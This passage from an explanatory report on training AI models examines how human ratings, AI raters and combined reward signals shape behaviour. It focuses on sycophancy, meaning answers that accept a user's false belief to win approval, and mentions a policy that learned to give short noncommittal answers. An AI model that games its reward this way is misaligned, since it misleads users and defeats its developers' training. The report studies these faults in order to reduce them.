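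After this research, they chose the right answer 74% of the time. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so they would have done about as well by accepting every answer. The research also made them more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. A second group had research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its argument, and scored 73%.

In an earlier experiment by Recchia and colleagues, with 192 people and an older model, some participants read an argument for each of the two answers before questioning the model. This did not improve their accuracy overall, but they did better on questions where the model was wrong. The result hints at a remedy, but the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, so it needs a separate test.

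People do better when the facts are easier to look up. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had 475 online workers judge 1,918 single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. The workers could search the web and spent an average of about 2.4 minutes per sentence. Their verdicts matched those of more careful human raters 75.1% of the time. In a later round, after many of the workers had practised, individual accuracy rose to 82.7%. Practice may not explain the whole gain, because they also spent longer on each sentence, about 4.6 minutes on average.

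The two studies differ in more than difficulty. Recchia and colleagues reworded many of their questions so that a direct search would not find the answer, and their participants read a complete argument before doing any research. The resident's question contains both easy and hard claims to check. A rater can find the day of the vote on the council's website in a minute, but may read for an hour without settling whether the shops would benefit.

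Domain experts may catch errors that other raters miss, as annotators with postgraduate degrees did in Wu and Aji's study of planted errors. Their expertise may need to match the subject closely. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) asked researchers to reconsider judgements that differed from an LLM judge's. Researchers judging topics near the edge of their field changed their answers to match the LLM judge's significantly more often than those judging their own specialism, who tended to regard the difference as a matter of opinion.

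Even experts with the right source disagree. For *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), two experts checked claims from AI-written medical conclusions against a published review of the evidence. They spent about six minutes on each claim and agreed on 69% of them (kappa 0.52). According to the paper, such disagreement can reflect legitimate differences in what experts consider important, so averaging their ratings may not bring the result closer to the truth.

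Both the health experts and the workers who judged Gemini's sentences checked only a small piece of text at a time. Jain and colleagues chose sentences because it was easier to collect reliable verdicts on them than on whole answers. A list of separate claims also removes much of the confident tone that misled the crowdworkers in the 2023 study. But neither group judged whole answers for comparison, so the results do not show how much splitting helped. Splitting also hides omissions, such as the missing arguments in the resident's original answer.

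### AI assistance for raters

Jain and colleagues built an AI rater that split each sentence into claims, searched the web, quoted evidence and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on every sentence, using the most common verdict as its rating and the share of runs that gave that verdict as its confidence.

This AI rater was more accurate than people overall, but less accurate on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower. On those, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority verdict of several people. The researchers therefore used people's verdicts for those sentences and the AI rater's for the rest.

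| Method | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority of several people | 80.6% |
| AI rater | 87.7% |
| AI rater, with people judging the uncertain sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people also seeing the evidence the AI rater had found | 91.3% |

The evidence probably accounts for less than the full two-point gain in the final step. Some of the people who saw it had already practised on the task, and in the later round, practised people with no assistance brought the combined accuracy to 90.3%. A cleaner test compared separate groups at the same time. On the 280 uncertain sentences, individual accuracy was 69.3% without assistance and 73.3% with search results and quoted evidence.

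Showing people the AI rater's reasoning and verdict as well as the evidence was no better than showing the evidence alone. They did very well on sentences the AI had judged correctly, but significantly worse than unassisted people on those it had got wrong. Once raters had practised, the evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and seeing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered it. These results favour a rating form that gives the annotator the relevant page of the council's website without an AI verdict.

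AI assistance can also help people notice errors they would have overlooked. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) describes a search for statements in summaries that the original text did not support. A language model proposed errors, and the researchers decided which were real. This raised the number of recorded errors from 1,627 to 2,131. Earlier annotators had judged 500 of the summaries free of factual errors, but 128 of these turned out to contain at least one. The researchers instructed the model to suggest too many errors rather than too few, which makes sense because a person can reject a false alarm but can't review an error that nobody has noticed.

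On some tasks, a developer may not need human raters. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), AI annotators that could check facts with outside tools matched the correct labels on long factual answers more often than human annotators did. Even without tools, GPT-4o's agreement with the correct labels rose from 63% to 78% with a more extensive prompt, which also had it write its own answer for comparison. The equivalent for a human rater would be to write down the day of the vote before reading the assistant's answer.

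### Two ways to measure bias

A rater can in principle look up the day of the vote, but not how much space each side of the high street debate deserves. In *AI's Political Architecture*, the political scientist Andrew Hall points out that even the Trump administration's demand for AI "free from ideological bias" gives no guidance on how to define or measure it.

Researchers can measure bias by asking people which way an answer seems to lean, or by sending an assistant mirrored requests and comparing the results. For example, the resident might ask for a speech in favour of closing the street while her neighbour asks for one against it. If she gets a lively speech and he gets a half-hearted one full of warnings, the assistant has treated them unequally. Neither would notice, because each sees only one speech. An ordinary rating form also shows only one answer, so a bias question on it can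 measure perceived slant but not unequal treatment.

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall put questions on 30 political topics to 24 language models and had Americans compare the answers in pairs for slant, without seeing the models' names. According to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people made 180,126 judgements. Both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models as leaning significantly towards Democratic views. They rated Google's models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. On 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly every model's answer as left-leaning, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business.

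OpenAI and Anthropic have since published tests that use LLM judges instead of the public. OpenAI's test, from October 2025, has about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. The judge scores each answer for five faults, including one-sided coverage and dismissing the user's view. Anthropic's test, from November 2025, has 1,350 pairs of mirrored requests, and the judge compares how thoroughly and willingly the model responds to each side.

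An LLM judge may itself be politically biased. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) had language models classify news articles by political position. The models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning, and they correctly identified 19.2% of far-left articles but only 2.0% of far-right ones. A judge that mistakes neutral text for left-leaning text could push the assistant being trained to the right of neutral while the assistant's bias score improved. Comparing answers to mirrored requests reduces the problem because some differences, such as a refusal or a much shorter speech, are obvious whatever the judge's politics. But an assistant should not always give both sides equal support. Two people on opposite sides who ask what the council's traffic figures show should get the same answer, even if it supports only one of them.

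### Whether a bias rating rewards agreement

People may see an answer as fair when it agrees with them, as participants did in Cheng and colleagues' experiments on personal conflicts. If the same happens with political questions, a separate bias score would bring back the preference for agreement that it was meant to remove.

The evidence from the American survey is more mixed. Democrats saw a lean towards Democratic views, which they would not have done if they had simply treated their own politics as neutral, so they can evidently recognise some slant in their own favour. In the same project, instructing the models to be neutral reduced the perceived left-leaning slant, particularly among Republicans, and raised reported satisfaction. Republicans may have valued the neutrality, or they may have liked the answers because these were now closer to their own views.

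A partial effect is enough to cause trouble. Suppose an answer's position a runs from −1 (wholly against closing the street) to 1 (wholly in favour), with 0 as an even-handed answer. Supporters of closure see an answer as fairest when a is 0.3, and opponents when a is −0.3. Each group takes off points for the distance from its preferred position:

supporters: F₁(a) = −|a − 0.3|  opponents: F₂(a) = −|a + 0.3|

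If each user rates the answer to their own question, and the assistant can tell which side the user is on, training favours an answer at 0.3 for supporters and −0.3 for opponents. With equal numbers on both sides, the average position is 0, so the assistant looks neutral overall even though its answers lean towards each user's side.

### Balanced panels and approval from both sides

A developer could instead show the same answer to a panel with equal numbers from each side, so that the assistant can't tailor its answer to the person rating it. But averaging the panel's scores may not identify the even-handed answer. In this example the average is −0.3 for every position between −0.3 and 0.3, because a shift within that range raises one group's score by as much as it lowers the other's. Moderately slanted answers therefore score as well as an even-handed one, and only extreme answers score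 lower.

Giving credit only for approval from both sides works better here. If the developer uses the lower of the two groups' scores, the result is

min(F₁, F₂) = −(0.3 + |a|)

which is highest when a is 0. The social network X uses a related principle for Community Notes, its system of user-written corrections, which generally appear only if people who have disagreed in the past both find them helpful. An average would also favour 0 if raters penalised large departures from their preferred position more than in proportion, so the choice of scale matters as well as the make-up of the panel.

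Requiring approval from both sides can do harm when one side is wrong about a fact. Suppose the council's figures clearly show that traffic has fallen, and 90% of supporters but only 30% of opponents approve of an answer that says so. A vague answer that avoids the figures gets 60% approval from each side. Both answers average 60%, but training on the lower of each answer's two scores would favour the vague one, by 60% to 30%. If both sides share a mistake, such as the wrong day for the vote, requiring approval from both doesn't protect against it.

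The rule is therefore safer for questions about values than for questions of fact. Most topics in the survey by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall involved trade-offs between values that facts alone could not settle. For an answer that mixes the two, a developer could first have people check its factual claims against sources, then ask the panel only about the balance of the arguments. This would prevent the panel from marking down a well-supported fact because one side disliked it, as long as the developer did not let a high bias score make up for a low accuracy score.

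The developer also has to choose which groups to balance. Equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans may suit a question about taxes in the United States. But the dispute over the high street might divide shopkeepers from cyclists, or residents from people who drive through, so a panel balanced by party could easily be mostly drivers.

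## How separate scores become one training signal

The training objective contains one reward, r(x, y), so a developer who collects several scores for an answer has to combine them or use them some other way. This choice determines whether a high score for one quality can make up for a low score for another.

### A reward model with five outputs

The reward models that Wang and colleagues trained on HelpSteer2 calculate a score for each of the dataset's five qualities in their final layer:

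r̂(x, y) = W · f(x, y)

Here f(x, y) is the long list of numbers that represents the request and answer inside the language model, and W is a table of weights that turns this list into five predicted scores. Training adjusts the model to reduce the squared error

loss = average over answers of Σₖ ( r̂ₖ(x, y) − rₖ )²

where rₖ is the annotators' score for quality k. If they gave an answer 4 for correctness, a prediction of 3 adds 1 to that answer's error and a prediction of 2 adds 4.

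This loss trains the reward model to score answers on an absolute scale, unlike the Bradley-Terry loss. A predicted correctness of 4 is better than a predicted 2 even if the answers respond to different requests. A developer needs a scale like this to set a minimum score for accuracy.

To rank answers, Wang and colleagues still combine the five predictions into one number, the weighted sum Σₖ wₖ r̂ₖ. They trained reward models with 70 billion and 340 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and published the weights wₖ for both. The table's weights for the larger model come from its model card, NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4-340B-Reward*.

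| Quality | 70B model, on a benchmark | 340B model, on a benchmark | 70B model, for training policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Correctness | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Coherence | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Complexity | 0.55 | 0.47 | – |
| Verbosity | −0.40 | −0.33 | – |

Wang and colleagues searched for the weights that did best on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model should score a chosen answer above a rejected one. The negative weight on verbosity shows one advantage of separate scores, since a developer can subtract the score for a quality that raters tend to overvalue.

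The helpfulness weight is more than twice as large for one model as for the other, although both learned from the same annotations. This is probably because the helpfulness and correctness scores are so closely correlated that the search could shift weight between them with little effect. The weights are therefore a poor guide to how much NVIDIA values either quality.

A large weight on correctness also did not guarantee a more truthful policy. When Wang and colleagues trained a policy on the three-part sum with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, its score on TruthfulQA fell from 0.603 to 0.563. The policy trained with DPO on helpfulness stayed at about 0.63 after a second round of training on pairs chosen by the three-part sum. They suspect that PPO did badly because the test used multiple-choice questions and few of the training requests did, so the fall may not reflect what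 the policy would say in conversation.

### What a weighted sum trades

The policy in the earlier example accepts the wrong day for the vote in half its answers. Approval averages 0.8 for these answers and 0.6 for those that correct the day. With β at 5, training on approval alone raises the share of answers that accept the wrong day from 50% to 73%.

Suppose annotators now rate accuracy too, and their ratings average 0.3 for agreeing answers and 0.7 for corrections. The averages are not 0 and 1 because some annotators miss the error or doubt the correction. The developer gives accuracy a weight w between 0 and 1 and approval the rest:

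r = (1 − w) · approval + w · accuracy

The reward advantage of agreeing is then

(1 − w)(0.8 − 0.6) + w(0.3 − 0.7) = 0.2 − 0.6w

By the covariance condition, training raises agreement if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. The sign changes at w = 1/3, so adding an accuracy score reverses the trend only if its weight is above 1/3. At w = 1/4, agreement still rises from 50% to 56%. At w = 1/2, the advantage is −0.1 and agreement falls from 50% to 38%.

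A sum also lets high approval make up for low accuracy. At w = 1/2, an extra 0.1 of approval cancels a loss of 0.1 in accuracy. A charming answer that accepts Friday might score 1.0 for approval and 0.3 for accuracy, giving a reward of 0.65. A curt correction that scores 0.5 for approval and 0.7 for accuracy gets only 0.60. If the policy can produce such charming but wrong answers, strong optimisation will make them common.

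A larger w penalizes errors more, but higher approval can still offset them. At w = 0.8, a gain of 0.4 in approval offsets a loss of 0.1 in accuracy. A larger w also gives less weight to approval ratings, which are useful for detecting answers that are rude, confusing or irrelevant.

### When approval leaks into the accuracy score

So far the accuracy ratings have been free of any halo effect. Now let a share h of each accuracy rating be a copy of the approval rating. (This h has nothing to do with the share of true answers that raters accept, for which the letter stood earlier.) An agreeing answer then gets 0.3(1 − h) + 0.8h for accuracy, and a correction gets 0.7(1 − h) + 0.6h. The advantage of agreeing becomes

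0.2 − 0.6w(1 − h)

The table gives the trained policy's share of agreeing answers, starting from 50% and with β = 5.

| Weight on accuracy, w | No halo, h = 0 | h = 1/2 | h = 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 1/4 | 56% | 65% | 69% |
| 1/2 | 38% | 56% | 65% |
| 3/4 | 22% | 47% | 61% |
| 1 | 12% | 38% | 56% |

With equal weights, agreement falls to 38% without a halo but rises to 56% when the halo, h, is 1/2. With that halo, agreement falls only if the developer gives accuracy a weight above 2/3. If h is greater than 2/3, no weight from 0 to 1 makes agreement fall, because agreeing answers then get the higher accuracy score as well.

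A developer could in principle go beyond this range and give approval a negative weight. At h = 3/4, any w above 4/3 would reduce agreement, and the weight on approval would then be below −1/3. But a negative weight penalises answers for being liked, and a developer rarely knows how large the halo is. Asking different people about accuracy and satisfaction is safer than subtracting the halo later.

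### Who chooses the weights

The developer can set the weights by hand, but researchers often choose whichever weights best predict overall preferences, as NVIDIA did in its search on RewardBench. Choosing weights this way can defeat the purpose of separate ratings. If a developer tuned the weights to predict users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users preferred answers that agreed with them, the best-fitting weights would favour those answers too.

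Fixed weights also can't adjust to requests that call for different priorities. Safety matters far more when a user asks about explosives than when a user asks for help with algebra. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) therefore lets the weights depend on the request. Its reward model, ArmoRM, has 19 outputs, including HelpSteer's five qualities and UltraFeedback's scores for truthfulness and honesty.

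In the first of two training stages, they took a Llama 3 reward model with 8 billion parameters and trained a new final layer to predict the 19 scores with a squared-error loss. The scores came from eight datasets, and no answer had all 19, so the loss skipped the missing ones. They rescaled every rating to a 0–1 scale. They kept HelpSteer's correctness and UltraFeedback's truthfulness as separate outputs, although the two are similar, because people rated correctness and GPT-4 rated truthfulness, under different instructions.

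In the second stage, they trained a small network, called a gate, that reads the request and outputs 19 weights. None of the weights is negative, and they add up to one. The reward is

r(x, y) = Σₖ gₖ(x) · r′ₖ(x, y)

where gₖ(x) is the weight on quality k for request x, and r′ₖ is the predicted score after a correction for length. Most of the scores were higher for long answers, so Wang, Xiong and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each one:

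r′ₖ = rₖ − λₖ · r_verbosity

They chose each λₖ so that the corrected score had no correlation with verbosity in the UltraFeedback data. A developer might try the same with satisfaction, to remove a halo effect from accuracy scores. But users often like an answer because it is right, so removing all correlation with satisfaction would also remove this legitimate correlation and penalise accurate answers that people liked.

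ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the single-score model it was built on and 89.3 for NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter model. Its second training stage used ten preference datasets, so some of the gain may come from extra data rather than from the separate scores.

The gate learns its weights from overall choices between two answers, through the Bradley-Terry loss. In the invented example, raters who judge by approval slightly prefer agreeing answers, so a gate trained on their choices would have to keep the weight on accuracy below 1/3 to predict them. The gate's input is the request, including any false belief in it, but not the answer. Depending on the raters' choices in the training data, it could learn to give accuracy more weight when a user states a fact, or less when a user seems attached to a belief. One of the ten datasets was Anthropic's HH-RLHF, in which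 Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a modest overall preference for the more agreeable answer.

Researchers still use these models, though not always as their creators intended. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) mixes pairs of ArmoRM's scores, such as honesty and safety, in fixed proportions without the gate to test how policies handle changing preferences. *reward-lens* (2026) examines how ArmoRM's preference between two answers forms from layer to layer. On average, the preference appeared at an earlier layer than in a single-score model, but the layer varied much more between pairs of answers, which the paper attributes to the gate.

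NVIDIA has retired its free hosted version of the 340-billion-parameter model, which NVIDIA's *nemotron-4-340b-reward* page marks as deprecated. But NVIDIA's *Reward Models*, a documentation page for its training-data preparation tool NeMo Curator, still lists the model for filtering conversations. The page also lists a smaller model that scores only helpfulness, correctness and coherence.

### Normalising several scores

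Many developers now train with group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The policy writes a group of answers to the same request, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the others:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

The result is the answer's advantage, A, which is different from the agreement indicator A in the covariance formula. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

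Developers with several scores usually add them up first and then normalise the total in this way. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that this loses information. Suppose a group of two answers is scored on two yes-or-no qualities. If one answer has neither quality and the other has one, the totals are 0 and 1. If the other has both, the totals are 0 and 2. Dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 in both cases, so an answer with both qualities gets no more credit than an answer with one.

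Their remedy is to normalise each score separately before adding:

Aₖ = (rₖ − group mean of rₖ) / group standard deviation of rₖ, A = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ

The answer with both qualities now gets 1.41, and the answer with one gets 0.71. A final step rescales the advantages across the whole batch of requests so they don't grow with the number of scores. Liu and colleagues call the method group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation, or GDPO.

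GDPO also prevents the most variable score from dominating the others, a problem that *Decomposer* (2026) points out in ordinary sums. This changes the effect of a given weight. In the invented example, agreeing answers score 0.2 higher on approval than correcting answers and 0.4 lower on accuracy. Normalising each score separately makes these gaps equal in size, so the break-even weight on accuracy rises from 1/3 to 1/2. A developer who switched to GDPO but kept w at 0.4 would turn a reward that slightly favoured correction into one that favoured agreement.

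The same rescaling can partly correct for a halo effect. When h is 1/2, the accuracy gap shrinks to 0.1, and a plain sum reduces agreement only if w is above 2/3. Normalising each score separately widens the gap again, so any w above 1/2 is enough. It would also magnify random errors in the ratings, and if h is above 2/3, it would magnify a gap that already favours the less accurate answer.

Normalisation also doesn't settle a direct conflict between two scores. Suppose a group contains two false answers that users like and one true answer that they dislike. With yes-or-no scores, approval is (1, 1, 0) and accuracy is (0, 0, 1). Every total is 1, so the group provides no training signal under ordinary GRPO. Liu and colleagues give these same scores as a case where GDPO preserves the differences. GDPO does preserve them within each score, but with equal weights the two sets of advantages cancel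 and the final advantages are again zero, so the developer still has to decide which quality matters more.

In experiments by Liu and colleagues, GDPO did better than GRPO on most measures. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to use software tools, and rewarded it for correct use and correct format. With GDPO, its accuracy averaged 32.8% and it used the right format 80.7% of the time. With GRPO, the figures were 30.2% and 76.3%.

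Other researchers adopted the method within months. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) applies it to an assistant that searches for information, and *APE* (2026) applies it to a system that rewrites requests for images. *BalCapRL* (2026) uses a variant for image captions. It also proves that if a developer adds scores before normalising them, training cannot distinguish between combinations of scores with the same total. These tasks are narrower than giving people advice, and their scores are less likely to reflect users' pleasure at being told they are right.

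### A minimum accuracy requirement

Adjusting the weights sometimes has little effect on what a model learns. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems within a length limit. They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5, but the model exceeded the limit about as rarely as before. It clearly exceeded the limit more often only when the weight was lowered to 0.25. Keeping an answer short is much easier than solving a hard problem, so the model learned to keep answers short first, almost regardless of the weights.

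Approval may be the easier score for an assistant too. A compliment takes a few words, whereas correcting a date may require a search. Liu and colleagues had more success with a rule, already used by some others, that counts the easier reward only if the answer does well enough on the harder one. Applied to accuracy and approval, with a minimum accuracy t, the rule is

r = w · accuracy + (1 − w) · approval, if accuracy ≥ t

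r = w · accuracy, otherwise

Approval adds nothing to the score of an answer below the minimum. If w and t are both 1/2, a typical agreeing answer gets 0.15 and a typical correction gets 0.65. Training then reduces agreement from 50% to 8%, compared with 38% for the plain sum. The unusually charming answer with an approval score of 1.0 also gets 0.15, so it now scores lower than the curt correction. Approval still raises the scores of answers that meet the minimum, so training favors kindly phrased corrections over curt ones.

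In the mathematics experiment, Liu and colleagues rewarded short answers only if they were correct. With GDPO, this raised accuracy on AIME, a difficult competition, from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of answers over the length limit from 0.2% to 12.3%. A minimum accuracy requirement would probably lower satisfaction in a similar way, since the policy could no longer please users with answers that fall below the minimum.

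Their programs could check every mathematical answer against a known solution, but human accuracy ratings are less dependable. With a halo of 1/2, the agreeing answers get 0.55 for accuracy and the corrections get 0.65. Both exceed a minimum of 0.5, so the rule has no effect and agreement rises to 56%, as with the plain sum. A minimum of 0.6 would exclude the agreeing answers and reduce agreement to 15%. With a halo above 2/3, the agreeing answers score higher for accuracy than the corrections, so any minimum that excludes them also excludes the corrections. A developer could choose the minimum by checking how the reward model scores answers with planted errors.

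An earlier system used a similar idea for safety. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, describe how Meta trained its chat model with two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, because the two aims can conflict and a single reward model may struggle to judge both. The training procedure switched between them:

r = safety score, if the request is a known safety risk or the safety score is below 0.15

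r = helpfulness score, otherwise

The safety reward model alone determined the score of an answer that looked unsafe, however helpful the answer was. For most other requests, safety did not affect the score once an answer passed the minimum safety level.

A developer could switch between accuracy and approval in the same way, but would have to choose the minimum accuracy score carefully. If the minimum were 0.5, a false answer that scored 0.45 for accuracy would get a reward of 0.45. An accurate answer that passed the minimum but that users disliked might get an approval score of 0.3 as its reward, so training would favour the false answer. This is less likely with a minimum as low as Meta's, because any answer that fails it gets less than 0.15. Liu and colleagues' rule, applied to the same two scores, avoids the problem because an answer that passes keeps its accuracy reward, and approval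 can only add to it.

Llama 2's rule also treats some requests differently, and a minimum accuracy score would need a similar exception. A poem or a joke may contain no factual claims to check, in which case a low accuracy score would be meaningless.

### A limit on the average

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, set a limit on average harm instead of choosing a weight for it. Annotators compared answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers trained a reward model R on the first set of judgements and a cost model C on the second. The policy then had to

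maximise E[ R(x, y) ] subject to E[ C(x, y) ] ≤ 0

where a positive cost means that an answer is harmful. Training handles the limit with a multiplier λ, which is never negative. The policy maximises E[R] − λ · E[C], while the algorithm raises λ if the average cost is above zero and lowers it if the cost is below. In effect this is still a weighted sum, but the algorithm finds the weight that meets the limit.

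For the resident's question, a developer could maximise approval while requiring accuracy to average at least 0.6. Since agreeing answers score 0.3 for accuracy and corrections score 0.7, the policy can agree in at most a quarter of its answers. With β = 5, the multiplier on accuracy settles at about 1.05, the value at which training reduces agreement to exactly 25%. The developer doesn't need to know this number in advance. "Average accuracy of at least 0.6" is also easier for other people to understand and question than a weight of 1.05.

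But the limit's effect depends on the quality of the accuracy scores. With a halo of 1/2, the measured average is 0.6 when half the answers agree with the mistake, so the same limit allows twice as much agreement with the mistake. A limit on the average also lets accurate answers to some requests make up for errors on others, so a policy could answer easy factual questions perfectly and still flatter users who hold false beliefs. A minimum score for each answer would prevent this trade-off, as would a separate limit for requests that contain a false belief.

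Shapira and colleagues propose that training must not make sycophancy more common than it is in the base policy. They derive the policy that meets this constraint while staying as close as possible to what ordinary training would have produced, and show that a developer can obtain it by subtracting a penalty from the reward for answers that agree with the user. In the invented example with approval alone, the penalty would be 0.2, just enough to cancel the advantage of agreeing and keep agreement at 50%.

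This constraint doesn't require a weight on accuracy, but the developer must be able to recognise when a user's belief is false and when an answer endorses it. A penalty on all agreement would also discourage the policy from agreeing with users who are right. The constraint only prevents sycophancy from increasing, so any sycophancy in the base policy remains.

### Asking for the desired scores

SteerLM, which NVIDIA used with the first HelpSteer dataset, trains a language model on the separate scores instead of combining them into a reward. Wang and colleagues describe four steps. First, the developer trains a model to predict several scores for an answer. Next, this model labels a large collection of requests and answers. The developer then trains a language model on the collection, with each answer's scores included in the input, so that it learns what answers with particular scores look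 like. In an optional last step, the trained model generates new answers for further training, but Wang and colleagues skipped this because it added little.

When the assistant is in use, the developer specifies the scores its answers should have. With HelpSteer, Wang and colleagues asked for 4 out of 4 on all five qualities. With HelpSteer2, whose answers were about three times as long, they got better results by asking for 4 on helpfulness, correctness and coherence but only 2 on complexity and verbosity. The developer can change these settings without retraining the model.

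An assistant trained with separate accuracy and satisfaction scores could likewise be told to write answers with an accuracy of 4 and any level of satisfaction, but it can do this well only if it was trained on suitable examples. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that HelpSteer2 doesn't represent every combination of scores equally, and that a model may do worse on the rare ones. Accurate answers that users dislike may be among the rarest if the data come mainly from ordinary conversations.

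The original method also had no check that an answer really deserved the requested scores. SteerLM 2.0, which Wang and colleagues introduced with HelpSteer2, adds one. It trains the model towards the distribution

P(y | a, x) ∝ P(a | x, y) · P(y | x)

Here a is the set of requested scores, P(y | x) is the probability that an ordinary fine-tuned model writes answer y, and P(a | x, y) is the reward model's estimate of the chance that this answer has those scores. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The formula resembles the one for the best policy in RLHF, with P(a | x, y) in place of e^(β·r).

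Because of this resemblance, high satisfaction can make up for low accuracy here too if the developer requests the top score for both. Suppose the reward model gives an answer that agrees with the user a 10% chance of scoring 4 for accuracy and a 60% chance of scoring 4 for satisfaction, and gives an answer that corrects the user a 60% chance for accuracy and a 10% chance for satisfaction. If the two chances are independent, both kinds of answer have a 6% chance of scoring 4 on both, so a policy that starts out agreeing 50% of the time continues to do so. If the developer requests only an accuracy of 4, agreement falls to 14%.

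In NVIDIA's tests, SteerLM 2.0 scored higher than any other method on MT Bench, which measures how well a model follows complex instructions over two turns. Its TruthfulQA score was 0.591, slightly below the 0.603 of the fine-tuned model used as the starting point for DPO and PPO, even though the developers had requested the highest correctness score.

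## Whether separate signals reduce sycophancy

A direct test of separate ratings would train two copies of the same model, one on raters' overall approval scores and the other on their separate scores for accuracy, helpfulness, bias and satisfaction. Everything else would stay the same, including the requests, the answers and the optimisation pressure. The researchers would then count how often each copy accepted a user's false belief. A limited search in October 2026 found no published experiment of this kind with human ratings.

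The closest experiments do not directly test whether separate ratings reduce sycophancy. Wang and colleagues trained policies on HelpSteer2's separate human scores, but tested them for truthfulness, not sycophancy. Liang and colleagues changed when the rater answered but kept the number of questions the same. The other evidence comes from rewards that a program calculates and from LLM judges.

### Five computed rewards

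Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, trained language models on a reward with five parts and measured sycophancy before and after. They generated 800 groups of prompts, 200 each on mathematics, physics, matters of opinion and political science. Each group has a question, a user's opinion, and two short passages of evidence, one for the opinion and one against it. In one group, the user believes a universal basic income would reduce poverty. One passage describes a Finnish trial in which recipients worked as much as other people, and the other cites research that such schemes reduce labour supply.

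The user presses the opinion at three levels: as a student with a feeling, as an economist, and as a Nobel laureate who is absolutely certain. Each group therefore produces six prompts. The model also answers the question with each passage but without pressure, and these answers serve as the reference. A small language model then estimates how likely one text is to imply or contradict another, and the five reward terms are calculated from these estimates.

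| Reward term | How it works |
|---|---|
| Pressure resistance | Falls if the answer contradicts the unpressured answer to the same evidence |
| Context fidelity | Rises if the unpressured answer implies the new one |
| Position consistency | Rewards implication and penalises contradiction, but only when the evidence opposes the user |
| Agreement penalty | Takes points off for hedging and for supporting the user's opinion |
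| Factual correctness | Repeats the context fidelity calculation, for mathematics and physics only |

The reward is a weighted sum of these terms. Mohsin and colleagues first fine-tuned each model on unpressured answers, then trained it with GRPO. In an early run, the policy learned to write very short, noncommittal answers. All the answers in a group then got about the same reward, so GRPO had nothing to learn from. The researchers solved this by giving no reward to answers under 60 words.

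The experiment used no human ratings, and no term in the reward measures whether a user would like the answer. The term for factual correctness compares the answer with the one the model gives without pressure, not with verified facts, so a mistake in that unpressured answer counts as correct. In mathematics and physics, two opposing positions can rarely both be right, so one of the two reference answers in each group is probably false. The reward trains a model to follow the evidence it is given, which is useful but differs from accuracy.

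The researchers retrained Llama 3.1, a Meta model, leaving out one term at a time to see whether each mattered. They used four main measures of their own.

| Term removed | Shift under pressure (lower is better) | Fidelity to evidence (higher is better) | Difference between answers to opposing evidence (higher is better) | Agreement and hedging (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.031 | 0.182 | 0.421 | 0.000 |
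| Pressure resistance | 0.155 | 0.175 | 0.408 | 0.007 |
| Context fidelity | 0.048 | 0.093 | 0.413 | 0.000 |
| Position consistency | 0.037 | 0.171 | 0.243 | 0.000 |
| Agreement penalty | 0.034 | 0.183 | 0.419 | 0.287 |
| Factual correctness | 0.040 | 0.152 | 0.417 | 0.000 |

Removing each reward term mainly damaged one measure. Mohsin and colleagues conclude that the terms govern independent aspects of behaviour. The pattern suggests that a model can learn from several terms at once without one overwhelming the rest. But the measures closely resemble the rewards and rely on the same small language model, so removing a reward would likely damage its matching measure. The correctness and fidelity terms also use the same formula, so removing one only reduces the weight on that formula.

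These measures have further problems. The paper's main text treats a high fidelity score as good, while an appendix describes it as a sign that a model ignores the evidence. In a check with artificial answers, answers that always agreed with the user scored 0.75 for fidelity, and answers that never gave in scored 0.001. The measures also detected little sycophancy before training, when Llama 3.1 kept its position on 97% of factual prompts. However, on SycophancyEval, the outside test that Sharma and colleagues built, the same model went along with a user's wrong suggestion 71.5% of the time.

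The SycophancyEval result is the more informative one because its questions are unlike the training prompts and the users in them do not claim to be experts.

| Model | Accepts a suggested wrong answer, before | After | Gives in to "Are you sure?", before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 71.5% | 55.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 78.1% | 61.2% | 4.7% | 1.2% |
| Mistral (7B) | 80.3% | 64.1% | 6.2% | 1.9% |
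| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 69.4% | 53.1% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 74.8% | 58.9% | 3.1% | 0.9% |

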